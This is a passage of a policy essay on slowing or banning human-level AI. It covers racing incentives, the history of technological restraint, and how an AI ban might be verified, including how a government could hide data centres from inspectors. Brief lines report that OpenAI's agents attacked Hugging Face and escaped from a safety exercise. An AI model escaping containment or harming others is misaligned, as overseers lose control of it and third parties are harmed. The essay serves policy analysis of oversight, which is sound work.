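In the two-builder game, one side's gain is the other's loss and building adds only danger, so the game doesn't explain why anyone would prefer slower building to a halt. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases. Suppose that AI built without a disaster is worth an extra 20 to everyone. If both sides build carefully, with a 5% risk, each gets 14 on average, more than the 0 from a halt. Building would remain better until the risk reached about 17%. But someone who thinks that even safe AI would displace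 people, and that this would be worse than going without the cures, would replace the 20 with a negative number. A halt would then be better at any level of risk. Amodei's calls are evidence that a leading builder will consider slowing down with others, but not that he would join a ban.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also unconvinced by the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example without leading. Mowshowitz concludes that competing on both safety and capabilities is a bad deal if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He seems right that Amodei's case for leading depends on how good those practices are.

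### Whether the rivals slowed down

Employees had raised the problem before their bosses did. On 28 July, workers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatures. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, though some may not want it used yet.

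John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. This can be enough to change what people do in a stag hunt, where each hunter stays at his post once he is confident that the others will, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would still gain by going ahead.

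The heads of the companies then said much the same in public. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the cofounder of Google DeepMind, all endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours. Grace had guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

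So far the results have been modest. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House calling for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman have since called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, and some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

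The clearest sign of restraint is that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. This shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, but not what Anthropic would do if slowing down meant losing the lead. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

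David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, suspects a commercial motive. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know the proposal was an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies get the government to write rules that suit them. In November he made the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's proposed law, arguing that large labs could afford to comply while businesses with many small custom models could not.

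The dare is an unfair test. A hunter who would gladly stay at his post with the others may refuse to stay there alone, and a company could likewise refuse to slow down by itself but be sincere about slowing down together. Competitors also have to be careful about antitrust law, which restricts agreements to limit competition, so Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need the government's help. But according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety, so the companies can't blame the law for everything they have failed to do.

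Sacks's point about costs is stronger. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop is a minor expense for Anthropic but could be a serious one for a firm of ten people. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when people can download and modify them. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the rule is a good one, because a rule can protect the public and also benefit the company that proposed it, just as a hygiene law can benefit restaurants that already have clean kitchens.

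### The United States and China

Amodei wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If the lead were eight months, they could stop for any shorter period and still finish first. Anthropic thinks democracies have a substantial lead in compute and wants export controls to preserve it. Better controls would give American companies more time to be careful, but they might also make China less willing to agree to anything.

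For longer delays, the two countries would have to slow down together. Amodei thinks they could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which made war less destructive but left each side with a deterrent.

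A speed limit can be more tempting to break than a halt, even though it sounds more achievable. Suppose both countries build slowly, with a 5% risk of disaster, so that each gets −5 in the two-builder game. A country that secretly speeds up is certain to win and improves its payoff to −1, even though it raises the risk to 10%. If both had stopped, starting to build would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. Cheating gains more under a speed limit because each country otherwise expects to lose half the time. Amodei describes evaluators inside the companies as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and the game suggests that he is right to put them first.

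Talks between the US and China have not produced a limit on how fast anyone may build AI. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. But Grace pointed out that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, as some Americans say, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Even the hotline could help, because the stability of a halt depends on its most optimistic member, and a government that hears about the other side's accidents may become less optimistic about its own AI.

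## Technologies that were banned, delayed or given up

If competition forced people to build every valuable technology, nobody would ever have given one up. Barnett and his cofounders at Mechanize allow exceptions to this rule only where a technology's advantages are small or slow to appear. Six cases test that claim. In each, somebody wanted the technology, and somebody could build it or expected to be able to soon.

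### Cloning people

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Within a few years several doctors were offering to clone babies for infertile couples. In 2002 a company called Clonaid announced that it had cloned a girl, but it never produced evidence. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so the obstacle is probably no longer biological.

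Many countries forbid human cloning, but no treaty binds all of them, and the United States has no federal ban. Grace lists human cloning among the valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, even though they have not explicitly agreed to avoid it. Most people find the idea repellent, and a doctor who tried it would risk causing many miscarriages and sick children.

It is less clear that anyone gave up much by not cloning people. Infertile couples have other ways to become parents. A dictator who cloned a brilliant physicist would have to wait 25 years for the clone to grow up, and the clone would inherit none of the physicist's knowledge. Since few people wanted human cloning, the fact that revulsion was enough to stop it is little evidence about whether human-level AI, which many companies want, could be stopped.

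### Editing embryos

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Most scientists agreed not to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so to make children resistant to HIV. His experiment produced twin girls and, as a court later revealed, a third child. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. He says the children are healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes in the New York Times that nobody has independently examined them.

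Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. In the United States, the main obstacle is a provision of about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It prevents the drug regulator from considering any clinical study that involves edited embryos, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains. Patents are another obstacle, because the Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

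Medical demand for embryo editing has been small, because most couples who risk passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and implant a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. Enhancement might be a much bigger market. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry argued that disease was a poor reason to edit embryos and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing would raise intelligence much, because so many genes affect it, but parents might pay for editing anyway.

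Companies have begun to test the restraint on making gene-edited babies. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Center for Genetics and Society) reports that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $30 million. A reporter told the radio station KQED that its backers include Sam Altman's family office. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Origin says it will work only in the United States and within the law. Berry, by contrast, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded team could do it in one or two years.

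Scientists are also moving closer to using gene editing in human reproduction. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing embryos with a more precise technique, though it never intended to start a pregnancy. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same DNA. That is a serious problem for a clinic, which can safely test only a few cells. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics. Egli denies that the work opens the way to enhancement, noting that the method proved toxic to embryos.

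Governments have taken different approaches to heritable genome editing. In July 2026 Japan made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). South Africa is still deciding. Its research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national consultation that began in October.

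The restraint has lasted 14 years with one known violation, but there was little temptation to break it for most of that time. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues against any use for at least another ten years, because the medical need is small, the safety unproven and the ethics unsettled. Better tools could remove the safety objection, and the restraint would then depend much more on law and disapproval.

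### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. There were 38 scientists in the group, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several had once hoped to build mirror cells themselves.

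Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of these scientists now want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. There is wide agreement that nobody should make a mirror-image organism, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing it is harder than expected. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so researchers have good reasons to keep learning how to make the organism's parts.

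As with AI, experts raised the alarm about mirror life before anyone had built it, and creating it once could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But the scientists who stopped gave up an ambition, whereas an AI company would be giving up its business. It is also much too early to call the restraint a success, because scientists can't yet create mirror life. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that they might be able to in ten to 30 years.

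### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of those benefits would go to people who hadn't paid, but a large country acting alone might still have a net gain of roughly $10 billion a year.

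Opponents of solar geoengineering have resisted research papers, outdoor experiments and deployment. A taboo kept publications to one or two a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist with a Nobel Prize, published a paper on the subject. By 2009 the annual number had passed 50. Between 2010 and early 2023, researchers made two attempts to test the method in the stratosphere, and campaigners helped to stop both. Nobody has deliberately cooled the planet this way, but in 2022 a small American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

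This restraint partly sustains itself. Governments won't use the method because nobody has shown that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments needed to show it. Anyone who wants to ban AI research until AI is provably safe should expect the same problem.

AI Impacts judges the risks of geoengineering to be much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. Many climate scientists disagree, and if they are right, countries have been prudent and had little temptation to resist. The damage from warming will also grow, so countries will probably find it harder to refrain from geoengineering than they have so far.

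### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is different because people had already built it and were making money from it. Local protesters stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its own after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Over the same period, France came to rely on nuclear power for most of its electricity.

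AI Impacts' table *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that restraint on nuclear power led to losses of $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, mainly because countries burned more coal. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. High interest rates and bad management also made American reactors expensive.

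The slowdown, which did not require a ban on reactor research, had a lasting effect on nuclear power. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If that fraction were 20%, ten doublings would cut the cost by 89%, but three would cut it by only 49%. The cost of nuclear power fell this way until about 1970. Then builders completed fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less, and nuclear power stayed too expensive to compete in many places.

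This might work less well for AI. A company can improve a model in its own data centre without selling it, although it would have less money to do so.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having any, and India, which had tested one device. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

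Several things held down the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and threatened to withdraw support from others, including South Korea and Taiwan. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to build the weapons and accepted inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left before its first test in 2006.

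Dozens of countries that could have built nuclear weapons have chosen not to for half a century. This is the best evidence against Barnett and his cofounders, who cited nuclear weapons as something nobody can forgo. But many of those countries had a nuclear-armed ally, which gave them much of the benefit of having the weapons themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their bombs. A ban on human-level AI would have to persuade the leaders to stop as well, which nobody managed to do with nuclear weapons.

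### Two surveys of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, collected many more examples for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He looked for promising technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt for any reason. He has described a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation.

Some technologies were held back by accident. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others were given up deliberately. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected. In a version of the essay for another forum, *The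 History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, he adds that he does not yet think restraint is the right strategy for AI.

AI Impacts used a much stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. By 2023 Jeffrey Heninger had investigated three of them: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

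Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this partly to the incentives of the people who approve research, who get blamed for allowing something harmful but hardly ever for the patients who die while they hesitate. Pfizer could perhaps have broken the rules and run a challenge trial anyway, but it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived.

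The same essay acknowledges that its biggest weakness is that the people who could have used these technologies would not have received most of the benefits. A trillion dollars is easier to resist when most of it would go to other people. For example, a vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned much more, because people would still have wanted the vaccine a month later.

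### Counting what never happened

Neither survey shows how often restraint works, because both started from apparent successes and nobody has counted the attempts. Suppose that 40 of Maas's 160 candidates turn out to be real cases of people giving up something valuable. The success rate would be 80% if people had seriously tried to stop 50 such technologies, but only 10% if they had tried to stop 400.

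The list of successes is also unreliable, and could be too long or too short. Maas points out that it may leave out cases. People remember the weapons that countries built, while abandoned designs end up in footnotes or classified files. People may also assume that an unbuilt machine would never have worked.

But the list may also be too long, since some technologies that look forbidden merely lost money. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003. The United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land thirty years earlier, which cut off many possible routes, but Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. It is hard to say whether the ban or the fuel bill hurt it more. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine, but their heavy, weak batteries seem a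 more likely reason.

Nuclear weapons are a rare case in which somebody has counted the attempts. Maas estimates that countries started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten countries built their own weapons, so about 70% of the programmes ended without producing any, which is a high rate for such a useful weapon.

Even a 70% chance that each country would abstain is far too low for a ban on human-level AI. If ten countries could build it and each decided independently, the chance that all ten would abstain is less than 3%. With only two countries, it is 49%. Real decisions are not independent, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions more or less together. But the calculation shows why it matters so much that few countries can currently train the most advanced AI. AI Impacts argues that two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, so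 preventing half of them does half the good, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone.

### How AI compares

The table gives rough judgements about the six technologies and human-level AI on features that affect how easily people can stop them.

| Technology | Military value | Profit for the builder | Facilities needed | Ease of copying | Visibility of violations | Public revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
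| Human cloning | Very low | Low | Fertility clinic | Moderate | Low | Very strong |
| Heritable editing | Very low | Low, unless enhancement works | Fertility clinic | Moderate | Low | Strong for enhancement, weaker for disease |
| Mirror bacteria | Low, since they could harm the user | Low | Laboratory | High, since they reproduce | Low | Strong among scientists |
| Solar geoengineering | Low | Very low | Fleet of aircraft | Moderate | High | Moderate |
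| Nuclear power | Low, apart from the fuel | Moderate, after many years | Very large | Low | Very high | Strong in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None | Very large | Low | Fairly high | Strong |
| Human-level AI | Probably very high | Very high | Very large for training | Very high after training | High for large data centres, otherwise low | Moderate |

AI is the only technology in the table that combines high military value with high profit. Governments wanted nuclear weapons, but no company could get rich by selling them to the public. Nuclear power did attract companies, but a reactor takes many years to build and decades to pay for itself. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay about the future of AI, argues that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later. Politicians who restrict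 AI would therefore be depriving investors of profits they expect soon.

AI also lacks several conditions that helped people give up other technologies. Maas mentions long projects with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. AI companies sell every generation of their models, and several of them compete. The taboo on geoengineering worked while only a few scientists were in the field, but thousands of people already have careers in AI.

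The size of the facilities is the most encouraging feature for supporters of a ban. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, just as making bomb fuel takes large plants. But while inspectors can recognise a nuclear reactor early in its construction, AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Unlike a warhead, a trained model is also a file, so someone who steals one can run as many copies as they have chips for.

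Public feeling could change faster than any of this. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection that people fear reactors because of the atomic bomb but associate AI with helpful chatbots. It concedes this for now, but argues that the real obstacle is ignorance of the danger, and that a society which makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam is clearly able to restrict things. That is true, but licensing still allows hairdressers to work, so it is much better evidence that governments can slow an industry than that they can close one.

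Accidents have often changed people's minds. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials the Tuskegee study, in which American officials withheld treatment from hundreds of black men with syphilis. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has helped change Amodei's position. A worse incident could change voters' minds too, though not necessarily in a sensible way. AI Impacts thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all.

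### Bans on use and bans on research

Most of the rules about embryos forbid a use of the technology rather than research on it. Japan's new law prohibits implanting an edited embryo but allows basic research if scientists submit their plans and then wait up to 60 days. The American spending rule also does not restrict privately funded laboratory work. Such rules are easy to justify because they do little to hinder science and because implantation is a clearly defined step.

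A ban on using a technology leaves it free to improve, so the temptation to use it grows. Egli's experiment broke no American law, and each experiment like it could bring edited babies a little closer. Blocking research avoids this problem, as the opponents of geoengineering understood, but it also prevents people from finding out whether they were right to worry.

A ban on use would be a poor fit for the most dangerous AI, because there may be no equivalent of implantation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise before they had been sold to any customer. A reader who commented on an earlier version of the AI Impacts essay *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* suggests drug development as a better model than nuclear power. Regulators control drug development itself, so a company needs permission before it tries anything on people. For AI, the equivalent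 would be permission for each large training run. The reader adds that rules limiting a model's abilities partway through training could be hard to write.

### Delay and permanent renunciation

People have delayed even very valuable technologies for decades. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists have also paused their own work voluntarily. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on precautions, and went back to work. That pause was short, and the biologists who had asked for it wanted to continue the research.

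Examples of people giving up a technology permanently are much harder to find. Human cloning has the cleanest record of the six cases, but thirty years without a cloned human is far too short to prove that nobody will ever clone one. Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms for about 250 years, by Maas's account, but it was a largely closed country with few foreign enemies, and it rearmed quickly once American warships arrived. A permanent ban on human-level AI would therefore have no real precedent. A ban of ten or twenty years would be in line with what people have managed before, though rarely with so much money at stake.

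The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist quoted by Undark, describes the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, people can easily control it but don't know what rules it needs, and by the time they know, it may be too late to change course. He thinks there should be a point in between when people know enough and can still act, and that embryo editing may reach it soon. Amodei thinks extra time is worth much more now than in 2023, which would put AI at about the same point. Opponents stopped the geoengineers before they could learn much. With AI the risk is acting too late, because companies are learning quickly and their customers already depend on what they sell.

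## Secret military projects and the case for open research

Rules that hold a technology back for long usually restrict research as well as use, and they give researchers a reason to hide. Opponents of a ban on human-level AI say that it would hand the work to secret military projects, with worse results than if companies had carried on in public. The objection combines two claims:

1. A ban would drive the research into secret state projects.
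2. Secret research is more dangerous than open research.

The objection to a ban assumes both that governments could hide the work and that secret work is more dangerous than open work. If governments could not hide it, other countries would catch them. If secret work were no more dangerous, a ban that drove research into hiding might be useless, but it would do little harm.

### Kurzweil's terrorists and McGinnis's garage

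In 2000, Kurzweil wrote that abandoning broad areas of technology would "only push these technologies underground", where the work would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". He expected less stable and less responsible people, such as terrorists, to end up with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Terrorists might manage to breed a virus in a rented laboratory, but they could hardly build a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city.

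A government could build human-level AI despite a ban. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that governments would not give up AI because it gives armies an advantage. If the United States gave it up alone, rogue nations would have even more reason to develop it. He also doubted that a treaty would help. Diplomacy had almost entirely failed to stop countries like North Korea from building nuclear bombs, even though a bomb takes a few known technologies and a great deal of equipment. AI could be developed in many ways, and people could research it "in a garage", so he called verification "a nonstarter". He also dismissed Joy's idea of an oath for scientists, because many governments would not let their scientists keep it and nobody can predict which discoveries will matter.

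McGinnis supports only the first claim. He worried about which countries would have AI, not about whether secrecy would make them careless, and he was happy for the United States to develop AI weapons. Instead of a ban, he proposed public funding for civilian research into AI that would not harm people, with panels of scientists choosing the projects as they do in medicine.

Much AI research in 2010 could be done in a garage, but training today's most capable models can't, so a ban would now be easier to enforce than he expected. Whether that lasts depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

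### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best evidence for the first claim comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a treaty that Joy admired. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. The convention, which took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined, including the Soviet Union.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, many of whom worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992. Western governments were suspicious but learned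 the size of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

So a state can hide the work of tens of thousands of people for about 15 years, even under a treaty it helped to write. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons in secret since the 1920s, so the convention did not drive open research into hiding. The ban may have encouraged it to do more, since a weapon is worth more when rivals have given it up. Fear may have mattered too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled believing that the Americans were also cheating. He visited American sites in December 1991, found no weapons programme, and emigrated to the United States the following year.

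Inspections might have reassured him much earlier, but the convention did not provide for any. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Joy wrote that enforcing relinquishment would take "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", on a much larger scale. No such regime existed for biological weapons. Diplomats were trying to negotiate one when he wrote, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

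The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence against a ban without inspections, but much weaker evidence against a ban with them. Biological weapons are also unusually easy to hide, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, whereas a data centre is harder to disguise.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips already hidden. They think governments could do the first two. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

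Finding hidden chips is harder. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is an uncomfortably high rough upper limit on the number of chips a secret project could have.

The chips are easier to find when they are running. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

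Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but they cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They admit that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A government could try to avoid leaving these clues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a government might be able to run a secret site without drawing power from the public grid, though getting rid of the heat would still be a problem.

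Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a government could secretly train a leading model on the seabed with 100,000 H100s. They think that power and cooling would be manageable, and that sensors would probably not notice the warm water except in calm shallows. Repairs would be the main difficulty, because nobody could reseat a loose connector inside a sealed steel capsule under 35 metres of water. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour.

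Construction would also attract attention. Building the capsules takes the same skills as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or one disguised as a factory more likely.

Even a hidden site with 100,000 chips would be small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if the trend continued, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100s, 25 times as many. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the secret project would need about three years of progress to make up for its smaller size. If a ban on research slowed that progress to a factor of 1.5 each year, the project would need about eight years.

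### How cheaper training helps the hidden project

The same progress makes hidden sites more dangerous every year. The table below again uses the invented figure of 10²⁷ operations to train human-level AI, falling threefold a year. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to train the model.

| Chips at the site | Today | After two years | After four years | After six years |
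|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 months | 26 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 6 years | 8 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 63 years | 7 years | 9 months | 32 days |
| 100 | 630 years | 70 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Today, only a site that satellites have a good chance of spotting could finish within a year. After four years, a site with only as much cooling equipment as a supermarket could do it, and after six years so could one in a container. At that point, a garage like the one McGinnis describes would be big enough. Chips are also improving, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that their computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Together with better methods, this would cut the electricity needed for a given result almost fivefold a year.

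The table assumes that the hidden project gets every improvement in method. It would get them without doing its own research if researchers elsewhere kept publishing. If a ban stopped most of that research and progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, then six years from now a site with 1,000 chips would still need more than five years to train the model. This is another reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

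### Visible buildings and hidden uses

A government could secretly carry out forbidden training in a data centre that everyone knows about. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, since the contracts are sometimes secret. Satellite images cannot show who is using a data centre, so inspectors would have to go inside.

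*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests borrowing a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their blueprints. The same check could reveal a room full of undeclared chips. The paper also recommends cameras, records that follow each chip from the factory, and protection for whistleblowers. The records and whistleblowers could still expose training that a government had spread over many small sites that look like ordinary buildings from above.

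Whistleblowers would help much more in some countries than in others. If each of a project's 200 researchers had a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be 87%. The Soviet programme stayed secret for far longer than that rate would predict. Biopreparat had about 30,000 employees, and 14 years passed between the start of the convention and Pasechnik's defection, which is roughly one major defection for every 400,000 years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would last about 400 years on average before someone exposed it. If the American government broke a treaty, the press would probably report it, but the United States could not count on Chinese researchers to expose their own government.

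China's limited supply of chips partly makes up for this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A secret Chinese project would therefore depend largely on foreign chips that China already has or can smuggle in. For the next few years, this limit is probably a better safeguard against Chinese cheating than informers.

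### What secrecy did to the Manhattan Project

The claim that secret research is more dangerous needs different evidence. People who expect a secret AI project usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and hardly any of them knew what they were making. When Harry Truman, then a senator, began looking into its spending, the secretary of war asked him to stop. Truman learned the details only in April 1945, after he became president and less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

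Joseph Stalin knew about the project much earlier. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery about nuclear fission. He found that the Americans and the British had stopped publishing on the subject. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge him to build one.

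The story probably exaggerates what Flyorov achieved. Soviet spies had already reported British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's officials did not need Flyorov to alert them. Other spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later passed on the American design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. Secrecy thus hid the project from the American politicians who might have restrained it, but not from the Soviet Union, its main future rival.

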